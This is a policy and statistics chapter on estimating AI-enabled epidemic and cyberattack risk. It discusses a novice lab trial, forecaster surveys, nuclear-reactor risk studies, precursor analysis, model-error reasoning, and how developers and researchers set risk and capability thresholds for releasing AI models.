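Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism depends heavily on how often people without laboratory experience could make a virus, and on how much AI would help them. The non-profit Active Site measured something close to this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with little instruction and no help from staff. Both groups could use the internet,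 and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

The main outcome was how many people completed three tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. This casts doubt on the ten-point gain Righetti assumed in his scenario, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have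 an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The intermediate results look better for the language models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people appear at step after step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data. It suggests that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

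A trial like this can make an attacker's success look more or less likely than it is. The organisers made the tasks easier than an attacker would find them by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some of the work and letting people do the tasks separately. But participants couldn't study at home, had only eight weeks, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

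### What forecasters expected

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The table gives each group's median.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, but their order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples the institute redrew from its data. The virologists may have done worst because people who find a task easy tend to forget how hard it is for a beginner.

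These predictions work like Cooke's seed questions, because they are close to the subject and have known answers. The institute scored everyone on 12 such questions and picked the best 15 forecasters, ten of them superforecasters and none virologists. Their median probability for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. The difference is small relative to the spread of all 77 answers, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%. Knowing who best predicted how novices perform in a laboratory therefore hardly narrows the estimate of the risk.

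Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute counted 26 who lowered their estimates, 30 who left them unchanged and nine who raised them, although it writes that most forecasters lowered theirs slightly.

The change was small partly because laboratory skill is only part of the risk the forecasters were estimating. The institute also asked them to imagine that a 2026 repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill roughly doubled it. In Righetti's formula, five times the laboratory success in every group would mean five times the risk. The forecasters' answers would make sense if about a third of the risk came from people whom AI could help in this way and the rest from other sources, such as laboratory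 accidents, which the question included.

The trial also bears on the experts' 1.5% estimate, which was conditional on a model matching the best team of virologists on the virology test. Participants could use o3, which had done this, so the condition was met during the trial. Yet the trial's forecasters gave 0.3% before seeing the results and 0.2% afterwards.

| | 2025 biorisk survey | Survey around the trial |
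|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 46 experts, with 22 superforecasters reported separately | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists |
| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | Human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage |
| Condition | An AI model matches the best virology team | None, but respondents had seen the trial results |
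| Median | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The difference in wording can't explain the gap, because the later question covers more events and should have produced a higher number. The larger share of superforecasters probably doesn't explain much either, since superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the earlier survey. A more likely explanation is that the experts of early 2025 expected a model that passed the test to be useful in a laboratory, and AI then helped less in the trial than people expected. But the two surveys had different respondents, so we can't know whether the original 46 experts still believe their 1.5% without asking them again.

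### The reactor study of 1975

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem half a century ago, and their estimates can now be compared with what happened. By 1975 American commercial reactors had operated for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a melt rate as high as one in 67 reactor-years. The government wanted a better estimate, so a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years building fault trees and event trees. The executive summary of the resulting report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living nearby at 1 in 5 billion. It described the accident probabilities as uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

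Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated". They found that Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look larger. The team had also dealt poorly with *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, which made the risk look smaller. The group said that no fault tree or event tree can be complete, but it considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

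In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, though they could still use them to compare designs and rank accidents by importance.

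Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, notes that WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and that both occurred in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this finding.

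The accident supports the decision to keep the rankings and drop the total. One accident is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since it could happen in the first few hundred reactor-years at almost any accident rate. But a single accident can show that a model's ranking of accidents is useful.

### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's reactors have now run long enough to test the probabilities too. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared them with the record up to the 2011 Fukushima disaster. For most individual plants, analysts had estimated the yearly probability of core damage at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. That record included three core-damage events over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. Rose and Sweeting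 (2016) estimated the rate of core melts from the accident record as 1 in 3,704 reactor-years. The table shows what each rate implies for 15,000 reactor-years.

| Yearly probability per reactor | Expected events | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 3,704 | 4.0 | 77% |

The record clearly contradicts the lowest figure as an average for all reactors, but three events are not very surprising if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Sornette and colleagues call the gap worrying but warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes more confidently from a Bayesian analysis that the accident record rules out the industry's estimates, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions.

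The result depends heavily on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three. If the total is five events instead of three, the chance of seeing at least that many under a rate of 1 in 10,000 falls from 19% to 2%. Counting five overstates the evidence, because one tsunami caused three of them, but counting three hides the failure of models that treated each reactor as independent. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that such models can't represent the dependence between an accident's cause and the safeguards against it, and therefore tend to underestimate the risk. They add that nobody can directly observe a plant's tendency to suffer core damage. Forty years without an accident at one plant are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 7%, and the worldwide record tests only the average across plants.

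Smaller accidents provide more data. Sornette and colleagues used 99 nuclear accidents and incidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with a tail index of about 0.7, while the early reactor studies, including WASH-1400, had predicted a much thinner tail. Accidents costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as those studies implied. The comparison is imperfect because the 99 events come from many kinds of nuclear facility and the early studies covered power reactors. The data also show, as a count of meltdowns could not, that operators became better at preventing accidents after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster but not at limiting them. The rate of incidents fell by about 70%, while the proportion that became very expensive hardly changed.

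A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks can be tested in the same way, because it predicts ordinary losses as well as catastrophic ones, and insurers record ordinary losses every year. Biological attacks of any size are too rare for this test.

### Near misses

Lewis and colleagues also recommended that the NRC analyse *precursors*, events in which some safeguards failed but the others prevented an accident. The NRC set up a programme for this in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For the first report, *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) identified 169 precursors from about 19,400 incident reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979.

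In a precursor analysis, the analyst takes the failures that happened as given and uses an event tree to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well. Adding up these chances and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate. In an invented example, 500 reactor-years produced 100 minor precursors with a 0.1% chance of becoming an accident, ten with a 1% chance and two with a 20% chance. The chances add up to 0.6, so the estimate is 1.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, although no accident has happened. Two thirds of the estimate comes from the two worst precursors, so it is sensitive to the analyst's judgement about them.

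The NRC reported an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. Notable events behind the estimate were Three Mile Island, an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a cable fire. The estimate was controversial because it was so high. If that rate had continued, 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years would have produced between 17 and 68 accidents instead of three to five. Either the method overestimated the risk or reactors became much safer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* gives some evidence of improvement, since it found signs of a lower rate as early as 1980 and 1981. Event trees alone had given estimates that were probably too low, so the two methods at least give a range for the true rate.

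For epidemic terrorism, the precursors are failed attempts. If everyone who could afford the equipment tried at the rate given by Righetti's central values, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or 5.2 in his scenario with AI help. This assumes that people who would fail in the laboratory try as often as people who would succeed. If every attempt became known, three or four years of data would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart at odds of 20 to 1. If only one in ten became known, it would take 30 to 40 years, still far less than 247 years.

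The 13 known pursuits of biological agents that Righetti cites come to only about 0.4 a year, which raises a question about the lower rate. Either most attempts never come to light, or people without the skills try much less often than this reading of his model implies. Police forces and companies that sell DNA could help settle this by reporting how many suspicious cases they investigate.

### Several teams, one system

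An analyst's range for each input doesn't include the uncertainty from the structure of the model. Organisers can measure some of that uncertainty by having several teams model the same system separately and comparing the results. The reviews of WASH-1400 came close to this. Lewis and colleagues couldn't say whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but found that its error bars were too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by Science Applications, Inc., drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It estimated that the mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at most four times too low, and that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

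AI risk models have had weaker tests. Two groups of SaferAI's experts reached different answers about malware, but both used a model SaferAI had already built. Righetti's 11 reviewers read his reasoning first. A proper exercise would give two or more teams only a description of the attacker and the target, and let each team choose its own steps, data and experts.

Agreement between teams is reassuring only if they could make different mistakes. If each of two teams has a 1% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If half of each team's chance of error comes from a shared source, such as the same loss database, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 1 in 200.

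### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability always depends on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

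Ord and colleagues think it is generous to assume that only one in a thousand scientific arguments is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation. The designers of a thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

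The main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The physicists who analysed the risk that it would create dangerous black holes gave no probability of disaster, but there is a published figure for an older collider at Brookhaven in New York. Before that collider started, physicists calculated that the chance of its creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The published figure would then be larger than the risk from a flawed argument only if the chance of disaster, given an error, were below about 1 in 1.5 million per year.

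If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true probability can be much higher but only very slightly lower. The objection that an error is as likely to make an estimate too high as too low is therefore fair for an ordinary probability but not for one this small. The table applies the formula to several estimates, assuming a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and a 1% risk if it is.

| Estimate from the model | Estimate after allowing for error | Change |
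|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 million times higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 11 times higher |
| 0.3% | 0.37% | 1.2 times higher |
| 10% | 9.1% | Slightly lower |

Most published estimates of the yearly risk of an AI-enabled epidemic are between 0.1% and 2%, so model error changes them less than the choice of experts does. Model error would matter a great deal if a developer claimed that an AI model added only a one-in-a-million risk.

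The hard part is choosing the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good value for this probability in the case of the Large Hadron Collider. One sensible choice is the probability the reader would have given without seeing the argument. Reference classes can supply this for an epidemic, but there is hardly anything to base it on for a collider destroying the Earth.

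To reduce the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and separate teams that argue for and against the danger. They also favour using several arguments that rest on different assumptions, so that if one fails, another still holds. They apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

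### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The Brookhaven argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays, often with more energy than any accelerator produces, have been hitting the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them. Ord and colleagues describe how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, five years after the collider started running, that people could not have observed any other outcome, because nobody would be alive to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed.

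If a universe had 1,000 inhabited planets and its laws of physics gave each a 1% chance of destruction every year, about seven would be left after 500 years. The people on those seven would have a record of 500 years without destruction. In a universe with harmless laws, the people on all 1,000 planets would have the same record. A civilisation that doesn't know which universe it lives in therefore can't simply apply the rule of three to its own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using evidence about when planets formed. If destruction were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that this result depends on a complex model of planet formation.

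Survivorship bias distorts estimates of the risk of human extinction, but it hardly affects estimates for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, because almost everyone would survive to count the deaths. A world with frequent extinction-level dangers would probably also have smaller disasters and near misses, which leave a record. Accidents that people survived are therefore better evidence about the risk of extinction from AI than the fact that humanity still exists.

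### Testing SaferAI's cyber models on 2026

Cyberattacks are common enough that predictions of their losses can be tested directly. By mid-2026 AI models could solve about 93% of Cybench, so on that benchmark they nearly matched SaferAI's hypothetical "saturated" model. Researchers could compare the losses SaferAI predicted for such a model with actual losses in 2026, but nobody appears to have published this comparison.

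Total losses would be a poor check, because their ordinary growth could hide a 20% effect, although a doubling would be obvious. Most reported losses also come from fraud, while most of SaferAI's scenarios involve breaking into computer systems.

Individual scenarios are easier to test. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses implies about 65 paid ransoms a year. That number would usually vary by about eight by chance, so a doubling would be noticeable within a year. But the baseline is a guess, so researchers should track changes within one data source, such as an insurer's claims from similar businesses in 2024 and 2026, rather than compare the actual number with 65.

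If losses stayed flat, SaferAI might have been wrong to assume that criminals get full use of the best models or that defenders don't improve. The benchmarks might also be poor predictors of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues consider a simulated 32-step attack on a company network the best public measure of whether a model can carry out a long operation by itself, and a model could do well on Cybench and still fail there. SaferAI could separate these explanations by publishing predictions for each step of an attack before the 2026 data arrive. If criminals broke in more often but the number of ransoms paid didn't rise, for example, the error would be in the later steps, not in the link between benchmark scores and hacking skill.

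## Using the estimates to set thresholds

Researchers can compare SaferAI's predictions with actual losses only after criminals have had the AI models for a year or so, but companies have to decide before then whether to release a model. They could compare the estimated harm with a fixed limit. This works only if analysts who repeat the estimate reach the same verdict, the company can't steer the estimate towards the verdict it wants, and the uncertainty is small enough to leave a clear verdict.

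### Which statistic to compare with the limit

Suppose an analyst estimates the expected deaths a year that a new AI model would add. Her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000, and her 90% range runs from about 32 to 32,000, a factor of 1,000. Righetti's reviewers gave ranges about this wide. The mean depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

σ = ln(1,000) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 2.1

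mean = 1,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 9,000

If the limit is 5,000 deaths a year, the AI model passes on the median and fails on the mean. The 95th percentile is more than six times the limit. All three summaries are valid, so a limit of "5,000 expected deaths a year" is ambiguous until the regulator specifies which one to use. The table shows how they change when the analyst is more certain.

| 90% range | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the true figure exceeds 5,000 |
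|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 to 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 3,200 | 1% |
| 100 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 13% |
| 32 to 32,000 | 1,000 | 9,100 | 32,000 | 22% |

A rule based on the median would treat all three rows alike, although the analyst knows far less about the risk in the last row. The mean is the right figure for weighing deaths against benefits, but in the last row about two thirds of the mean comes from the most extreme 5% of the distribution, where the analyst has the least evidence.

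A regulator can derive the statistic from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, the regulator should block the model when

10 × p > 1 − p, so p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

This is the same as comparing the 91st percentile with the limit, and it would block the models in the last two rows. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the regulator would use the median and allow all three models. Koessler and colleagues treat how to weigh these mistakes as one of the value judgements behind any risk threshold, and think it prudent to leave a larger safety margin for severe and irreversible harms.

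Using the mean or a high percentile also gives the developer a reason to study the risk, because better evidence usually narrows the range and lowers the figure. But the developer can get the same reduction by claiming more certainty than it has, and experts' ranges are usually too narrow even when nobody stands to gain from the result.

### Repeating the estimate and steering it

Estimates of the same risk can differ enough to change whether a model passes a threshold. If the limit were 5,000 extra deaths a year, the AI model in Righetti's scenario would fail on his own estimate of 12,000 but pass on the 2,000 implied by the medians of the six experts who reviewed his work.

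How often two teams reach opposite verdicts depends on how far the true harm is from the limit. If teams make independent lognormal errors and two teams typically differ by a factor of three, they will disagree half the time when the true harm is exactly at the limit, 28% of the time when it is three times the limit, and about 5% of the time when it is ten times the limit. The typical difference may be larger than a factor of three. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways how often criminals with a strong AI model would complete an attack on a large company, and got 60% and 8.4%.

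Setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, but point out that it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. The company could choose sceptical experts, leave out scenarios or divide the risk into small parts. Nine scenarios that each add $900 million a year would each fall below a $1 billion limit, although together they add $8.1 billion. American space regulators used to limit the risk from each of three launch dangers to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

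Companies have even more discretion in choosing the baseline. Suppose ten companies have similar models ready for release. Each can argue that its own model adds almost no harm because attackers will be able to use the other nine, even though the ten models together add all of the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to, and they want regulators to define the baseline clearly. OpenAI's biological threshold fixes one by measuring a model's help relative to the tools available in 2021.

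Regulators could check companies' estimates or make their own, which would take a lot of expertise. They could also require outside assessors. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could each estimate one stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any of them to aim for a particular overall estimate. But each stage's probability has to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, which may be harder for people who see only one stage.

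### Where to put the limit

AI regulators can't copy a risk limit from other industries. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Applied to all 8 billion people, that limit would allow an AI model to add 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Limits on large accidents are much stricter. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. For 100,000 deaths, N is 10,000, so the limit is 1 in 10 trillion a year, or a hundred-millionth of an expected death a year. Both limits are for people living near an installation, but applying them to the whole world shows how much the result depends on which one a regulator copies. No AI risk model could demonstrate a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, because the chance that the model is wrong would be far higher.

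Acceptable risk also differs between industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A cost-benefit analysis would be a more principled way to set a threshold. Maritime regulators did one by calculating aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefit because much of that benefit, such as scientific discoveries, may not appear in the developer's accounts.

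Many regulators use two limits. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Britain's nuclear regulator sets its limits for a member of the public's risk of death at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year, a factor of 100 apart. The range between the limits gives a regulator a way to handle doubtful cases. But if the limits for the analyst's AI model were 100 and 10,000 deaths a year, her 90% range would include both.

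### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds or both

The most ambitious proposal is to use risk thresholds directly. Touzet and colleagues describe a version in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with a limit before certifying a model for use. Jackson and colleagues also want quantitative thresholds that allow for uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. A direct limit applies in the same way to biological and cyber risks because it is set on harm itself, and it lets companies find the cheapest safeguards.

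Touzet and colleagues reviewed the nuclear industry, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with requirements that apply whatever the estimate is. Those requirements still protect people if the estimate is wrong. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for AI models because they don't understand well enough how the models work, so a wrong estimate would matter more for AI than for a reactor.

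Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should mainly help to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much harm is acceptable. Analysts then use a risk model to find the level of ability at which an AI model would exceed that limit, and the developer tests for that ability. The limit should inform the decision but not determine it, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A company might also compare a risk estimate directly with the limit, for example when deciding whether to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

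With the central values in Righetti's model, each percentage point that AI adds to science graduates' laboratory success rate adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or about 780 expected deaths a year. If the limit is 1,000 extra deaths a year and AI changes nothing else, the capability threshold depends on the assumed severity of an epidemic.

| Deaths per epidemic | Gain in laboratory success that reaches the limit |
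|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32 percentage points |
| 2.5 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.3 percentage points |

The uncertainty has moved from the estimate to the threshold. This is still an improvement, because analysts argue about severity only once and every developer can use the same threshold. But the central threshold is too small to test for directly, because detecting a rise from 1% to 2.3% would take roughly 1,500 people in each group of a trial. The largest published laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. A developer would have to measure something easier, such as a benchmark score, and then estimate how it relates to laboratory success.

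Others would rely on capability thresholds alone, at least for now, because capabilities are easier to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies' cyber thresholds have mostly settled on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help.

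This agreement is looser than it sounds. Several companies' thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what these words mean. It also lists how test results translate into risk as an open question. Jackson and colleagues criticize many thresholds for having only weak links to evidence. The categories are also unclear, since the Forum classifies Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues classify the same sentence as one based on outcomes.

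A company that sets a capability threshold without a risk model still assumes something about harm, or it would have no reason to choose one ability over another. Koessler and colleagues' approach requires the company to write that assumption down, which is useful even if the estimate is inaccurate, because other people can then challenge it.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to derive thresholds that every developer could share. For cyberattacks, they estimated the harm from public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They divided the $500 billion baseline into ten kinds of attack and estimated how many extra attempts the model would cause. For example, their baseline included 80 million mass phishing attempts a year. They assumed that AI would add 20%, or 16 million, and that 12% of the added attempts would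 succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm, for a total of $19.2 billion.

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year. They compare it with a reference of $1 billion, taken from the property-damage figure in California's Senate Bill 53, although that figure applies to a single incident. To get below the reference, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The table shows their results for different kinds of access.

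| Access to the model | Added harm a year if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Online with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Only vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
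| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Almost all of these numbers rest on the researchers' own assumptions, as they say repeatedly. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they chose the factors for each kind of access without a source. For example, they assume that vetting blocks 99.9% of use by amateurs but only 91% of use by the most capable state attackers. They did not run a Monte Carlo simulation, so the range reflects only the uncertainty in the baseline.

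The researchers are most confident that public access would exceed the reference, because this holds across the whole range of baselines. But it also holds for much weaker models. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crime, and they assume this harm even if the model can't carry out a complex attack. Such a model would stay below $1 billion only if it increased the number of common attacks by no more than 0.2% to 0.4%, instead of the 10% to 20% they assume. By this standard, companies would have to restrict almost any publicly available model that helps criminals write messages.

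The total also omits effects that could raise or lower it. The researchers assume that defenders get no help from AI, but calculate that even if better defences cancelled all the added common crime, about $18 billion would remain. They also apply AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

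Real losses would be a poor check on the total, because $68 billion is only about 14% of the baseline.

### A trigger that doesn't need the dollar figure

For their lowest threshold, Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should add safeguards once its model completes the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. They don't use the dollar estimate to set this threshold. They argue that it would be sensible even if the harm estimates changed, because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack.

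To allow for chance, they say the trigger should depend on a confidence interval. Testers run the attack a fixed number of times and calculate a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact confidence interval for the true success rate. The threshold is crossed when the lower end of the interval is above zero, which happens whenever the model succeeds at least once. For example, with one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval is 0.3% to 45%. The rule is therefore the same as "any full completion", and a single lucky run is enough to cross the threshold, which the interval was supposed to prevent.

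The number of attempts then matters a great deal. The table shows how likely a model is to cross the threshold.

| True success rate | With 10 attempts | With 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

A stricter rule could require the lower end of the range to be above 5%, which takes three successes in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice in ten attempts, would stay below the threshold. Mythos Preview would cross it with the six successes in its latest evaluation, and barely with the three in an earlier one. Anterola and colleagues avoid such a cut-off because someone would have to justify choosing 5% over any other number. That is a reasonable argument for using "any full completion" as the rule, as long as everyone agrees on the number of attempts in advance.

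They also fix the computing budget at 100 million tokens per attempt. In earlier tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that chose its own budget could keep a capable model below the threshold by using fewer tokens.

With these conditions, outside testers can reproduce the result, which nobody can yet do with the dollar estimate. However, the proposal's capability threshold and dollar estimate don't support each other. In Koessler and colleagues' approach, the harm estimate determines the capability threshold. In this proposal, the estimated harm from a model that never completes the simulated attack is already about fifty times the $1 billion reference, so the dollar estimate would put the threshold at a much lower level of capability.

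Two releases from April 2026 illustrate the case for a shared threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own cyber threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold. A shared threshold would have covered both models, but no authority could enforce it. Anterola and colleagues note that Senate Bill 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own published framework, not for failing to meet a standard shared with its competitors.

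### Biology and automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number for biological attacks. They looked for a test like the simulated network attack but found none that covers every stage, has been accepted by several companies and still leaves current models room to improve.

Instead, they describe what a threshold would look like if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates into a distribution for the increase in the overall chance of success. Developers would have to add safeguards if the 90th percentile of that distribution exceeded a set value, such as a doubling, and if the increase came from the stages that depend on materials and hands-on work. A model could cross this threshold even if the median expert expected a small effect, because a 10% chance of a doubling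 would be enough. The rule would be strictest when experts report the most uncertainty.

Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm for AI that automates AI research and used the speed of progress instead. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the normal rate, which over a year adds one extra year of progress. OpenAI's refers to five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, that also adds one extra year, because each month adds four extra months of progress. The researchers therefore propose a threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

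They tested this on Mythos Preview, which scored 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year, which didn't cross the threshold. Anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation, but the trend comes from only two older models, and Anthropic calculated the scores from benchmarks it chose. The result also doesn't measure how much harm faster progress would cause.

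### What companies and the EU do

Google DeepMind's thresholds come closest to the language of risk models. For both cyberattacks and biological weapons, the threshold is help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". But the threshold doesn't specify how many deaths or dollars count as "severe", so an outsider can't repeat the company's assessment.

Anthropic has acknowledged that the wording of its thresholds is hard to apply. Its lower biological threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It added that its higher threshold, read literally, would already cover "many models", and that it would probably revise the wording. Its policy no longer lists in advance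 the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the developer must instead make a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm.

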